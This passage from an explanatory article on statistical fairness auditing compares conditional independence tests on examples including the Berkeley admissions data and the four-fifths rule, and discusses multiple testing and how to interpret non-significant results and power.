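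Four people are also enough to build a test that achieves the bound up to a constant. The UCI statistic, which averages over sets of four, does this, and Kim and colleagues proved that it still does when its p-value comes from shuffling. But if each of 200 applicants is equally likely to fall in any of 240 strata, only two or three strata can be expected to contain at least four people.

This worst-case bound applies to an auditor who wants protection against every possible pattern of unfairness. An actual lender's unfairness may be much easier to detect. If B does worse in every stratum, for example, the CMH test can detect it with only a pair of applicants in each.

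### When empty strata set the cut-off

The large-sample versions of the chi-squared and G-tests can be far worse than the bound requires, because empty strata raise their cut-offs. Suppose an auditor defines 200 strata, but all 100 applicants fall in one. The lender approves all 50 members of A and refuses all 50 members of B. The chi-squared statistic is 100 and G is 139, but the cut-off with 200 degrees of freedom is 234, so neither test rejects fairness.

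Kim and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the ratio of strata to observations grows without limit, however slowly, the worst-case power of both tests falls to zero, even against a large departure from independence. Their worst case is essentially the one above, with perfect dependence and nearly all the data in one stratum.

The UCI test can still have substantial power in this setting if the ratio of strata to observations grows no faster than the sixth root of the sample size. Empty strata don't affect permutation versions of the chi-squared and G-tests either, but Kim and colleagues say it is an open question whether these tests reach the best possible sample complexity.

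### Continuous variables and hidden dependence

If the conditioning variable is continuous, such as exact income, no two applicants share a value. Every stratum then contains only one person, which leaves no one to compare them with and so no evidence. The auditor instead has to compare people with similar incomes and assume that small differences in income don't matter.

*The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (Shah and Peters, 2018) proves that some such assumption is unavoidable. If a test rejects at most 5% of the time under every conditionally independent distribution with a continuous conditioning variable, it also rejects at most 5% of the time under every dependent distribution. This is true at every sample size, so more data don't help. It is also true when the other two variables are discrete, like group and loan decision, but not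 when the conditioning variable takes only a few values.

Conditioning on more variables reduces power because a continuous variable can contain hidden information. *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (He, Pogodin et al., 2025) gives an example in which two quantities both depend on the thirtieth decimal place of a third. The two seem strongly related, and the third seems irrelevant, to anyone who doesn't look at that digit. But once the third is known exactly, knowing one of the two doesn't help predict the other.

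The same could happen with a lender. Suppose this digit of a credit score is even for every member of A and odd for every member of B, and the lender approves people with even digits more often. Given the exact score, group provides no further information about the decision, so the null hypothesis is true. But an auditor's data would look just like data from a lender that openly favours A. A test that must not raise false alarms about the first lender therefore can't detect the second lender's favouritism.

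Shah and Peters construct such a fair counterpart for any unfair distribution and any test by hiding one variable in the far digits of the conditioning variable. They show that even large disparities can go undetected, because every test misses some dependent distributions that are a substantial distance from every independent one. They conclude that choosing a test requires knowledge of the subject.

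Many practical tests offer a weaker guarantee. Their false alarm rate approaches 5% for each fair system as the data grow, but no single sample size is large enough for all fair systems. *Conditional Independence Is Not (Quite) Pointwise Testable* (Sutherland, 2026) shows that no test with this guarantee can be certain to detect every dependence eventually, and that for some dependent distributions its long-run power is barely above 5%. But there is a test with this guarantee that has long-run power above 5% against every dependence and detects all dependence above a chosen threshold with a probability that approaches 100%. These results assume unlimited data, so they offer little reassurance about an audit of a hundred people. For discrete strata, Sutherland proves that some tests have a valid false alarm rate at every sample size and are certain to detect dependence in the long run.

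### Why regression and kernel tests fail in practice

Real credit scores don't encode group in their thirtieth decimal place, so an auditor may reasonably rule that case out. One way to do so is to assume that a regression can predict both the decision and group membership from the conditioning variables. Shah and Peters built a test on this idea, the generalised covariance measure (GCM):

1. Predict each applicant's chance of approval from income and the other conditioning variables, without using group.
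2. Predict each applicant's chance of belonging to A from the same variables.
3. Subtract each prediction from the actual value, coded as 0 or 1, and multiply the two differences.
4. Average the products over all applicants and divide by the standard error.

If the lender is fair and the predictions are accurate, the average product is close to zero. A positive average means that members of A get more loans than their other characteristics would predict. The test doesn't require each person to have an exact match in the other group, so having many variables doesn't by itself leave no one to compare. With 100 people, accurate predictions and evenly mixed groups, the GCM would have about 85% power against a 30-point gap, as much as a test on a single table.

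The test tolerates some inaccuracy because only the product of the two prediction errors matters. Shah and Peters require the product of the mean squared errors to shrink faster than 1/n, so each regression can improve fairly slowly. But errors that don't shrink do more harm as the sample grows. Suppose both predictions are 10 percentage points too low at high incomes and 10 points too high at low incomes, so the product of the errors is 0.01 for everyone. With 100 applicants, the false alarm rate rises only from 5% to about 7%. With 2,500, a fair lender fails the test about half the time, and with 10,000 it almost always fails.

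He et al. found the same mechanism behind false alarms in the kernel-based conditional independence (KCI) test, a more flexible relative of the GCM. A kernel is a function that measures how similar two cases are. The KCI test uses one kernel to set the weight given to pairs of cases with similar values of the conditioning variable, so it can detect dependence that changes across that variable's range. He et al. prove that a valid test with real power would be easy to construct if the true regressions were known, so the difficulty comes entirely from having to estimate them.

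In one of their simulations, the test rejected a true null hypothesis 21% of the time when the same features affected both the two variables' averages and the variables' dependence on each other. The rate was 10% when separate features played these two roles. Fitting the regressions on separate data doesn't solve the problem, because their errors can still overlap.

Choosing the width of the kernel on the conditioning variable is like choosing the width of an income band. He et al. simulated a dependence that alternated between positive and negative as the conditioning variable increased. A very wide kernel averaged the two signs to zero, as the GCM does, and missed the dependence. A very narrow one left too few similar cases to compare. Choosing the width with the highest estimated power made the test more sensitive, but with only 200 cases to fit the regressions, this method tended to select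 widths that picked up regression errors, and false alarms rose sharply. With 1,000 cases, the false alarm rate stayed under control, so choosing the width this way is riskiest in a small audit.

### Fine strata or coarse strata?

An auditor who uses strata faces the same choice. Fine strata leave few people to compare, but coarse strata can make a fair lender look unfair.

How severe this is depends on the number of variables. Take a fair lender whose approval rate rises steadily from 10% for the poorest applicant to 90% for the richest, and suppose A's share of applicants rises in the same way. An auditor with 100 records divides them into income bands of equal size:

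| Income bands | Apparent gap in favour of A | People left after paying one per band |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 points | 99 |
| 2 | 6 points | 98 |
| 5 | 1 point | 95 |
| 10 | 0.3 points | 90 |
| 50 | Almost 0 | 50 |

With one well-behaved variable, there is little conflict between removing confounding and keeping power. Five bands remove nearly all the confounding and reduce the effective sample by only five people. Once there are a few bands, doubling their number cuts the remaining gap to about a quarter of its size.

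With three such variables, no number of bands from two to five gives both good control and good power. Five bands for each variable make 125 strata, and if the 100 applicants are spread evenly, only 31 are left after subtracting one for each occupied stratum. Two bands for each make only eight strata, but they control each variable as crudely as two bands control income in the table.

The example assumes smoothness, meaning that approval rates and group shares change gradually with income. This assumption fails near a sharp cut-off, such as a minimum income for a loan, but the auditor can reduce the resulting error by placing the edge of a band at the cut-off. The data can't confirm smoothness at a scale finer than the gaps between applicants' incomes.

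Strata can be much smaller under a different assumption, that the association has the same direction in all of them. In *Multiscale Cochran-Mantel-Haenszel Scanning for Conditional Dependency*, Kang, Mao and Ma (2026) describe the usual conflict: strata must be small enough to prevent false alarms but large enough to reveal an association. For two groups and two outcomes, they keep about ten people in each stratum and let the number of strata grow with the sample. They prove that, given a large enough sample, the CMH test then detects any association that never changes direction, provided the strata narrow quickly enough and the distributions are smooth. The test also worked in simulations with five people per stratum at moderately large sample sizes.

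Kang and colleagues form the strata by splitting the data at the median of one variable, then splitting each part at the median of the next, and so on. This gives strata of equal size and doesn't depend on units of measurement. But 100 people in strata of about ten allow only about three rounds of splits, which would split three variables once each and leave a fourth unused. The method can therefore use sparse strata, but the strata are still coarse. It also assumes a common direction across strata, so a lender that favours A at low incomes and B at high incomes could pass.

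A regression avoids splitting the data into ever more strata by assuming a form for the relationship. A model of approval that adds up separate effects of income, credit score and employment needs only a few coefficients, whereas stratifying requires a separate approval rate for every combination. If the lender treats credit scores differently for the self-employed, the model misses this. When self-employment is also more common in one group, the omission can look like discrimination or conceal it.

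The auditor can avoid relying on such a model by controlling group membership. Shah and Peters note that conditional independence becomes testable, even with continuous variables, if we know the distribution of one of the two variables given the conditioning variable. An auditor knows this distribution when submitting fictitious applications and assigning the group signal, such as the applicant's name, by coin toss. The chance of each signal is then 50% at every income, whatever the lender does. The auditor can redraw the signals many times to get a valid p-value without forming strata. Records of real applicants don't allow this, because nobody assigned their group at random.

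## When do different tests of the same data disagree?

Two valid tests can give opposite results on the same records because they are sensitive to different patterns of disparity. The best-known example is the 1973 graduate admissions data from the University of California, Berkeley. The CMH test, which adds up signed differences across departments, gives no clear evidence that admission depended on sex. The chi-squared test and the G-test, which respond to any difference in any department, give strong evidence that it did.

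### The Berkeley admissions data

The standard dataset covers 4,526 applications to Berkeley's six largest departments. According to R Documentation's *Student Admissions at UC Berkeley*, 44.5% of the men and 30.4% of the women were admitted. The counts have an uncertain history. *UCB applicants*, which documents another version of the data, notes that the 1975 *Science* paper on these admissions doesn't print them.

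| Department | Men admitted | Women admitted | Women expected | χ² | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 512 of 825 (62%) | 89 of 108 (82%) | 69.6 | 17.25 | 0.00003 |
| B | 353 of 560 (63%) | 17 of 25 (68%) | 15.8 | 0.25 | 0.61 |
| C | 120 of 325 (37%) | 202 of 593 (34%) | 208.0 | 0.75 | 0.39 |
| D | 138 of 417 (33%) | 131 of 375 (35%) | 127.4 | 0.30 | 0.59 |
| E | 53 of 191 (28%) | 94 of 393 (24%) | 98.9 | 1.00 | 0.32 |
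| F | 22 of 373 (6%) | 24 of 341 (7%) | 22.0 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Total | 1,198 of 2,691 (45%) | 557 of 1,835 (30%) | 541.6 | 19.94 | 0.003 |

The expected numbers assume that each department admitted men and women at the same rate.

An auditor who ignores departments will find a large disparity against women. If admission had been independent of sex overall, about 712 women would have been admitted, but 557 were. The chi-squared statistic for this comparison is 92.2 on one degree of freedom, according to the University of Toronto's *The Berkeley Graduate Admissions Data*. But 51% of the men and only 7% of the women applied to departments A and B, which admitted nearly two thirds of their applicants. Most women applied to departments that rejected most applicants of either sex. This pattern, in which a gap in the combined data disappears or reverses within strata, is called Simpson's paradox.

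Within departments, women received 15.36 more places than expected. The variances of the six departments add up to 154.7, so the CMH statistic is 15.36² / 154.7 = 1.52 on one degree of freedom, and the p-value is 0.22. With the continuity correction, the statistic is 1.43 and the p-value is 0.23. A Penn State analysis gives 1.43 without the correction because its table has one more man admitted to department D.

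The chi-squared statistic, summed over the six departments, is 19.94 on six degrees of freedom (p = 0.0028). The G statistic is 21.74 (p = 0.0014). Both tests reject fairness at the 5% level.

Nearly all of this comes from department A, where women were 20 points ahead. Without that department, chi-squared is 2.69 on five degrees of freedom (p = 0.75). The evidence of unequal treatment within departments is therefore evidence of an advantage for women in one department, which is very different from the disparity in the combined data.

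#### Why the CMH test misses department A

Women received 19.4 more places than expected in department A. Chance variation there has a standard deviation of 4.7 places, so the surplus is more than four standard deviations. The CMH test adds the surpluses across all six departments and compares the total with its chance variation, which has a standard deviation of 12.4 places. If the other five departments had admitted exactly the expected numbers of women, the total would have been 19.4 places, or only 1.6 standard deviations, with a p-value of 0.12.

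The other departments reduce the total. Women fell short by 10.9 places in C and E together and gained 6.9 in B, D and F, which leaves an overall surplus of 15.4, or 1.2 standard deviations.

G can be divided exactly into a part for each of these patterns. A shared advantage or disadvantage across all departments accounts for 1.53 of the 21.74 (one degree of freedom, p = 0.22), and this part is almost equal to the CMH statistic. Differences between the departments' odds ratios account for the other 20.20 (five degrees of freedom, p = 0.001). The two tests are therefore consistent, because women had no clear advantage or disadvantage on average but the odds ratios differed between departments.

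The R manual page for the CMH test uses the same data as a cautionary example. After adjustment for department, the test shows no evidence of association, but a check on whether the odds ratios differ gives a p-value of 0.003. The page says that the CMH test "cannot be used" here. That is too strong for an auditor testing the null hypothesis of fairness because, as noted earlier, the odds ratios are all equal if that hypothesis is true. The auditor would still be wrong to treat the CMH result as evidence about each department.

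#### The omnibus tests on the same data

Omnibus tests can also give different p-values from one another. In the permutation results from Kim and colleagues given earlier, UCI's p-value was 0.04, eight times as large as chi-squared's.

Department A is again the reason. Because 88% of its applicants were men, chance affects its admissions less than admissions in C or D, where the sexes were more evenly mixed. Chi-squared divides each department's squared difference by that department's own chance variation, so an unusual result in A stands out. UCI weights departments by size without making this adjustment, so the noise from C, D and E partly hides A's result.

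#### A tenth of the applications

Suppose Berkeley had received only 453 applications, with the same proportions in every cell. Women's admission rate in department A would still be 20 percentage points higher than men's. But chi-squared grows in proportion to the number of applications, so it would be 2.0 instead of 19.9, and the p-value would be 0.92. Testing department A alone would give a p-value of 0.19. With these proportions, the chi-squared test would need about 2,860 applications to reject fairness.

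A random sample of 453 applications from the full data wouldn't reproduce the proportions exactly. Chance differences would usually make chi-squared larger than 2.0, but the test would still reject only about 15% of the time. With a sample of this size, all the tests would usually agree because none of them would reject.

### Which pattern suits which test?

A directional test has more power than an omnibus test when the disparity runs in the same direction in every stratum, and less when the disparity is concentrated in a few strata or changes direction between strata. Suppose a company has six departments, each with 50 applicants from group A and 50 from group B, and hires about half of them. The table shows the approximate power of both tests for four patterns of disparity.

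| Disparity | CMH test | Chi-squared test |
|---|---|---|
| 12 points against B in all six departments | 84% | 57% |
| 17 points against B in three departments, none elsewhere | 55% | 57% |
| 30 points against B in one department, none elsewhere | 23% | 59% |
| 12 points against B in three departments and against A in three | 5% | 57% |

The chi-squared test has nearly the same power in every row because it adds up squared differences, and their total is similar in all four patterns. The CMH test is more powerful when at least four of the six departments share the disparity. It has no power in the last row, where the 5% is just its false alarm rate.

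The auditor can often judge which pattern is more likely from how the decisions are made. If one algorithm scores everybody, a bias in the score will probably favor the same group in most strata, and the CMH test is the natural choice. If different people decide in each stratum, as when each department admits its own graduate students, one may be unfair while the rest are fair.

An auditor who can't tell in advance which pattern of disparity to expect can run both the CMH and chi-squared tests with a cut-off of 2.5% for each, and reject fairness if either test does. The overall false alarm rate then stays at or below about 5%. For the company with six departments, this procedure has at least 76% power against the disparity in all six, compared with 84% for the CMH test alone. Against the disparity in one department, it has at least 48% power, compared with 59% for the chi-squared test alone.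 These are fairly small losses of power in return for protection against both patterns. For the Berkeley data, the procedure rejects fairness because the chi-squared p-value is 0.0028, which is below the cut-off of 0.025.

#### Eight simulated patterns

Kim and colleagues compared chi-squared, G, UCI and wUCI in eight simulated scenarios. All four are omnibus tests, so the results don't apply to the CMH test, but they show that the location of the dependence also matters among omnibus tests. Each dataset had ten strata and two variables with up to 20 categories each. The researchers computed p-values for every test by permutation, which controlled false alarms, and estimated power from 10,000 simulated datasets.

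Chi-squared had the most power when one rare combination of categories was much more frequent than expected under independence. UCI did well when the dependence was among the most common categories. When all categories were about equally common, the tests performed similarly, except for chi-squared at large sample sizes. wUCI did best in a scenario taken from another paper, where the less common categories of one variable matched those of the other.

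The other four scenarios varied the strata. In two of them, the first stratum had only two categories per variable and the other nine had 20. Chi-squared and G worked well when the dependence was in the nine large tables but had low power when it was only in the small one, because random variation in nine tables of 400 cells can easily hide a difference in a table with four cells. UCI had the opposite strengths, because the small stratum dominates its total.

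In the last two scenarios, UCI did better than the classical tests when the larger strata had the stronger dependence, and worse when the smaller strata did. wUCI ranked second in both. No test performed best in all eight scenarios. Kim and colleagues consider their two tests more robust overall, and note that chi-squared in particular can fail badly in its worst cases.

They also compared the tests on real data, a set of 53,940 diamonds. They divided the prices into 100 intervals and asked whether price was independent of clarity, which has eight grades, among diamonds of the same colour or the same quality of cut. They treated the full dataset as the population, so they knew for certain that it was not. They then drew 10,000 random samples at each of various sizes. Chi-squared detected the dependence much less often than the other tests. The wUCI test did best, slightly ahead of UCI.

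For most fairness audits, the diamonds result is a weak reason to prefer wUCI. The table of price by clarity has 800 cells in each stratum, many with very few diamonds, whereas an audit of two groups and two outcomes has four cells in each stratum. With four cells, the omnibus tests differ mainly in how they weight the strata, as they did for the Berkeley data. An audit that uses detailed ethnic categories or many price levels is more like the diamonds example.

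### Small-sample tests in hiring research

American employers have compared groups' hiring rates for decades, often with few applicants, so industrial psychologists have studied which test to use. *Testing for adverse impact when sample size is small* (Collins and Morris, 2008) compared the false alarm rates and power of several tests. It found that significance testing has limited value in small samples because every test had low power.

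The widely used Z-test performed reasonably well except in extremely small samples. It divides the difference between two hiring rates by its standard error, and with the usual pooled standard error it gives the same result as Pearson's chi-squared test without a continuity correction. Upton's test, which multiplies Pearson's statistic by (N − 1) / N, is the same as the CMH test for a single stratum. It sometimes controlled false alarms slightly better than the Z-test but usually gave similar results. Collins and Morris advise against Fisher's exact test and Yates's continuity correction because both are too conservative and have substantially less power.

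A small example shows how much power is at stake. Suppose ten people from each group apply, and the employer's true hiring rates are 70% for A and 30% for B. Enumerating all possible results gives these figures:

| Test | Chance of detecting the 40-point gap | False alarms if both rates are 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher's exact test | 24% | 1.3% |
| Z-test | 42% | 4.2% |
| Mid-p | 42% | 4.2% |

Fisher's test misses the gap three times out of four. The other two tests have more power, mostly because they also detect the gap in results such as seven hires from A and two from B, for which Fisher's p-value is 0.07. They still miss it more than half the time.

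The mid-p test rejects exactly the same tables as the Z-test here, but the two can differ when one group is tiny. Suppose 20 people from A and two from B apply, and the employer turns down one person. If the process is fair, the chance that this person is from B is 2 / 22, or 9.1%. Whenever the person is from B, the Z-test rejects fairness with a statistic of 3.2, so its false alarm rate with these totals is 9.1%. The mid-p test doesn't reject, because its p-value of 0.09 is too high.

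Biddle and Morris found the same trade-off in simulations of typical hiring data. The mid-p test outperformed Fisher's test across a wide range of conditions. It controlled false alarms better than the Z-test when samples were very small, but sometimes had slightly less power. The mid-p test is therefore a sensible default for a single table with a few dozen people, unless the auditor needs a strict guarantee on false alarms.

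### The four-fifths rule

Many employers use a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule instead of, or alongside, a significance test. Under this rule, there is evidence of adverse impact if one group's selection rate is less than 80% of the highest group's rate. The rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which American federal agencies adopted in 1978.

The four-fifths rule and the tests often disagree. In the loan table, the approval rates were 65% and 35%, a ratio of 54%, so the lender fails the rule even though no standard two-sided test within income bands rejects fairness. At Berkeley, women's admission rate for all departments combined was 68% of men's, which also fails the rule. Only department A fails on its own, because men's admission rate there was 75% of women's.

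The four-fifths rule does not account for sample size, so it produces many false alarms in small samples. The table shows roughly how often a fair employer would fail it in either direction.

| Applicants per group | Employer hires 50% | Employer hires 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 56% | 69% |
| 50 | 26% | 69% |
| 200 | 3% | 45% |
| 500 | Less than 0.1% | 24% |

The rate is so high for selective employers because they hire few people. A fair employer that hires about five of 50 applicants from each group will often hire six from one and four from the other, and the resulting ratio of 67% fails the rule.

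However, the rule misses fewer real disparities than the Z-test. If the true hiring rates are 50% and 35% and there are 50 applicants per group, the rule flags the disadvantaged group about 71% of the time, compared with about 34% for the Z-test. An organisation that uses the rule only to decide what to investigate might accept this trade-off. But a ratio below 80% from a few dozen applicants is very weak evidence of discrimination.

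A large sample removes the false alarms, but the rule can still pass a clear disparity because it depends only on the ratio of selection rates. Suppose an employer accepts 48 of 50 applicants from A and 40 of 50 from B. The ratio is 83%, which satisfies the rule, but the employer rejected five times as many people from B, and the Z-test gives a p-value of 0.014. With 5,000 applicants per group, even selection rates of 50% and 47% differ significantly, though their ratio of 94% also satisfies the rule.

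#### Its current standing

The federal guidelines behind the rule may not last much longer. In April 2025, President Donald Trump ordered agencies to give low priority to cases based on disparate impact, according to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026). The Justice Department went further in June 2026, when its Office of Legal Counsel issued *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). The opinion calls the guidelines unconstitutional, arguing that they allow liability for unequal effects without regard to an employer's likely intent and so push employers to consider race. It also notes that the guidelines were still in effect.

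The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces employment discrimination law, has since moved to withdraw them. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. According to the law firm Ogletree Deakins, rescinding them is one of ten actions on the agency's regulatory agenda, which states what the agency intends to do and doesn't change existing law.

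Statistical evidence would still matter if the guidelines were withdrawn. The Justice Department's opinion doesn't amend the Civil Rights Act or abolish private lawsuits and state-law claims, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). Plaintiffs in such cases must still show a disparity. Under the opinion, they would also have to show that a specific practice caused it and that an equally effective alternative would cause less of it, and a p-value can't establish either.

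New York City's Local Law 144 requires an independent bias audit of automated hiring tools. The audit reports each group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. The law sets no passing ratio and doesn't require a significance test. Under the rules the city adopted in 2023, the auditor may leave out the ratio for any category with less than 2% of the data, but must justify this and still publish the category's size and selection rate.

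A percentage is a poor way to decide which groups are too small to report. In an audit of 200 applicants, a group of four makes up 2% of the data, so the auditor has to publish a ratio that is almost entirely due to chance. With 100,000 applicants, the auditor may leave out a group of 1,900 (1.9%), though that is more than enough people to detect a moderate disparity. Setting a minimum number of people, or reporting an interval around each ratio, would deal with the problem more directly.

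### Choosing a test after seeing the data

A 5% false alarm rate applies to a test that the auditor chose in advance. An auditor who tries several tests and reports one that rejects raises false alarms more often. An employer who reports one that doesn't reject can make a real disparity harder to find.

If all six departments are fair, the CMH test and the chi-squared test each reject 5% of the time in large samples. An auditor who runs both and reports either rejection will raise a false alarm about 9% of the time. An employer who admits a disparity only if both tests reject will do so wrongly about 1% of the time. If one department were unfair by 30 points, requiring both tests to reject would detect it at most 23% of the time, because the CMH test seldom rejects in that case.

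Choosing the direction of a test after seeing the data makes false positives more likely. A one-sided test at the 5% level allows a 5% chance of a false positive in one direction. An auditor who first looks at which group did worse, and then tests only for harm to that group, allows 5% in each direction, or 10% in total. With ten applicants per group and a fair employer that hires half of them, the Z-test's false positive rate rises from 4.2% for a two-sided test to 11.6% for a one-sided test chosen this way.

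#### Choosing the groups or strata

The choice of strata can change the result more than the choice of test. With the Berkeley admissions data, an auditor could report a large disparity against women by combining the departments, a significant disparity in favour of women by stratifying by department, or no significant disparity by leaving out department A. The right choice depends only on the question the auditor meant to answer, so the auditor should write that question down before looking at admissions by sex.

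Testing small pieces of the data separately can hide a disparity. Suppose a company has 20 branches, each with three applicants from A, three from B and three vacancies. These numbers are too small for Fisher's test to ever reject fairness at a single branch. If A gets 38 of the 60 jobs, the company can truthfully report that no branch shows a significant disparity, but the CMH test across all the branches gives a p-value of 0.008.

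Lawyers have used similar arguments. Gastwirth and Mehta (1992), in *The Usefulness of Exact Statistical Methods in Equal Employment Litigation*, question whether judges should prefer a non-significant result from a test with no power to a significant result from a powerful one. They also object to the argument that a disparity would no longer be significant if the employer had hired one or two more people from the minority. This argument makes the test stricter, although it sounds like a check on whether the evidence is robust.

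Suppose that, for the ten-person groups, a court accepts a significant result from Fisher's test only if the result would still be significant with one more hire from B. The false alarm rate falls from 1.3% to 0.3%, and if the true hiring rates are 70% and 30%, the chance of detecting the gap falls from 24% to 11%. A court could reasonably want a lower false alarm rate, but it should know how many real disparities it would then miss.

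### Tests over many subgroups

An audit of sex, ethnicity, age and their combinations can involve dozens of tests. If all the null hypotheses are true and each independent test has a false alarm rate of 5%, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40% with ten tests and 64% with 20. The simulated clinical audit described earlier combined 16 diseases with 15 patient characteristics, giving 240 comparisons. At the same 5% rate, a completely fair system would produce about 12 false alarms on average.

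There are three common corrections. Suppose tests of five subgroups give p-values of 0.004, 0.012, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.30.

| Correction | How the auditor applies it | Rejections |
|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | Compare every p-value with 5% / 5 = 1% | 1 |
| Holm | Compare the smallest with 5% / 5, the next with 5% / 4, and so on, stopping at the first failure | 2 |
| Benjamini-Hochberg | Find the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most 5% × k / 5, and reject the k smallest | 4 |

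Bonferroni and Holm both limit the chance of any false alarm to 5%, whether or not the tests are independent. Holm never rejects fewer hypotheses than Bonferroni, so Bonferroni has little advantage except simplicity. Benjamini-Hochberg gives a weaker guarantee that, on average, at most 5% of the rejections will be false alarms. Its basic version requires the tests to be independent or positively related in a certain way. Benjamini-Hochberg suits an audit that lists subgroups to investigate, but Holm is safer if a single rejection could lead to an accusation.

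Corrections also let an auditor pick out the most extreme stratum after seeing the data. Department A stands out in the Berkeley data, and an auditor who noticed this only afterwards has in effect tested all six departments. Multiplying department A's p-value by six gives 0.0002, so the result is still significant. At a tenth of the sample size, the same calculation gives a p-value above 1, which counts as 1.

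Any correction for multiple testing makes the tests miss more disparities. Suppose each subgroup is large enough for a single test to have 80% power against the smallest disparity that matters. With 20 subgroups, Bonferroni's cut-off is 0.25%, and the power for each subgroup falls to about 41%. The auditor would need about 90% more people in every subgroup to restore it to 80%. Tarone's method recovers some of the lost power by leaving out subgroups that are too small for any result to be significant. Deciding in advance to test only a few subgroups recovers more, but leaves the others unexamined.

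## What does a non-significant result say about fairness?

A non-significant result is evidence of fairness only to the extent that a fair system is more likely to produce it than an unfair one. In a small audit, a fair system is only slightly more likely to do so. A test at the 5% level gives a non-significant result for a fair lender 95% of the time. With 50 people per group, it also gives a non-significant result for a lender with a 10-point gap 83% of the time.

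### The weight of a verdict

The test fails to reject a fair system with probability 1 minus its size, and an unfair one with probability 1 minus its power. The ratio of these probabilities measures how strongly the verdict favours fairness:

weight of a non-rejection = (1 − size) / (1 − power).

For the audit with 50 people per group, the weight is 0.95 / 0.83 = 1.14. The auditor multiplies the earlier odds of fairness by this number. If someone thought the lender equally likely to be fair or unfair, their odds move from 1 to 1 to 1.14 to 1, and the probability of fairness rises from 50% to 53%. In a larger audit with 80% power, the weight would be 0.95 / 0.20 = 4.75 and the probability would rise to 83%. A sceptic who initially gave fairness a 20% probability would move to 22% after the smaller audit and 54% after the larger one.

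Repeating a weak audit adds little evidence. If ten independent audits of 50 people per group all fail to reject, their combined weight is (0.95 / 0.83)¹⁰, or 3.9, which is less than that of a single non-rejection from an audit with 80% power. Pooling the same records into one audit of 500 people per group would raise the power to 89% and the weight of a non-rejection to 8.5.

Medical researchers met this problem before fairness auditors did. *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) describes a trial of two treatments for bleeding veins that enrolled 100 patients, although its planners had calculated that it needed 1,800. The trial had a 5% chance of detecting the difference they considered worthwhile. With a size and a power of 5%, a non-rejection was equally likely with or without that difference, so it had a weight of exactly 1 and gave no information about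 whether the difference existed. The researchers nevertheless concluded that the treatments were equally effective.

Altman and Bland also describe 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs given after heart attacks. Only five found a significant effect, but the pooled results showed that the drugs reduced deaths by 22%. Doctors were slow to recognise the treatment's value because most of the trials had non-significant results.

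### Unfair by how much?

The weight of a non-rejection depends on how large a gap the auditor counts as unfair. With 50 people per group, the weight is 4.75 against a 27-point gap, 1.14 against a 10-point gap and 1.005 against a 2-point gap. The same result is therefore fairly good evidence against a very large disparity at the lender, but almost no evidence against a small one.

Either side in a dispute can exploit the choice of disparity used to calculate an audit's power. A lender can advertise high power against a disparity that nobody suspected, and a critic can dismiss any audit as underpowered by choosing a disparity close enough to zero. Schachtman Law's *Improper Claims That Studies Lack Power, Made Without Specifying An Alternative Hypothesis* (2013) objects to the second tactic in court cases, and calls a claim of low power meaningless unless it states the alternative hypothesis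 and the significance level. The parties can prevent both tactics by agreeing, before anyone sees the data, on the smallest disparity that matters.

### What the verdict leaves out

The weight of a non-rejection is useful to a reader who knows only that a test was not significant. A reader who has the p-value and the direction of the gap, or the table itself, can judge the evidence more precisely, because non-rejections with p-values of 0.06 and 0.90 provide very different evidence.

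A non-significant result can favour fairness even when the data behind it favour unfairness, as in the loan table. The exact test rejects a fair lender 2% of the time (its size) and a lender with the 30-point gap 41% of the time (its power). A non-rejection is therefore 0.98 / 0.59 = 1.66 times as likely with the fair lender. But group A got exactly 13 loans. With the same loan totals, that happens 4.0% of the time with the fair lender and 27.2% of the time with the unfair one, so the actual result favours the unfair lender by 6.8 to 1.

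That comparison is biased towards the accusation because it uses a disparity estimated from the same data. A stricter comparison uses a gap about half as large, with an odds ratio of 2 in each band. The result is still 4.5 times as likely under that gap as under fairness.

High power doesn't prevent such reversals. Greenland (2012), in *Nonsignificance Plus High Power Does Not Imply Support for the Null*, warns that a test with 90% power can fail to reject the null hypothesis even when the data support the alternative more. For example, an audit with 515 people per group has 90% power to detect a gap between 50% and 40%, and its test rejects the null hypothesis if the observed gap is at least 6 points. An observed gap of 5.5 points is closer to 10 than to zero, but the test doesn't reject.

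#### Confidence intervals

A 95% confidence interval contains the disparities that a test at the 5% level would not reject. It answers the auditor's question more directly than a verdict because it shows which disparities remain plausible. For the loan table, the interval runs from 1 point in favour of B to 54 points in favour of A, if we ignore the income bands and combine Wilson intervals for the two approval rates. An audit of 1,000 people per group that found approval rates of 50% and 49% would have an interval from about −3 to +5 points. Both results are non-significant, but only the second rules out a large disparity.

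In the trial of treatments for bleeding veins, the interval included differences in cure rates of up to 20 percentage points. A reader who saw it would have been unlikely to call the treatments equally effective.

Hoenig and Heisey (2001), in *The Abuse of Power*, argue that power calculations add nothing once the interval is available. They criticise a common rule that accepts "no effect" if the test doesn't reject and had high power against an important effect. Suppose an auditor clears any lender that the test fails to reject, provided the power against a 10-point gap is at least 80%. The auditor observes a 3-point gap in each of two audits:

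| People per group | 95% interval | Test rejects zero gap? | Verdict under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 385 | −4 to +10 points | No | Cleared |
| 5,000 | +1 to +5 points | Yes | Not cleared |

The larger audit is much better evidence that the gap is below 10 points, but the lender passes under the rule only in the smaller one. More data should make it easier to show that a disparity is small.

Defenders of power analysis reply that this misuses it. Error Statistics' *Nonsignificance Plus High Power Does Not Imply Support for the Null* (2016) attributes Greenland's problem to how people interpret power, not to power itself. Both sides can be right. Power is the correct basis for planning an audit and for judging a result reported only as significant or non-significant, but it is calculated without the audit's results, so it can't replace them.

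### Power from the observed disparity

Some researchers respond to a non-significant result by calculating the test's power to detect a disparity of the size they observed, which is called observed power. They treat high observed power as a sign that the null hypothesis is true, and low observed power as a sign that the study was too small. Hoenig and Heisey found articles in 19 applied journals that recommended power calculations after non-significant results, and some statistical programs routinely report observed power.

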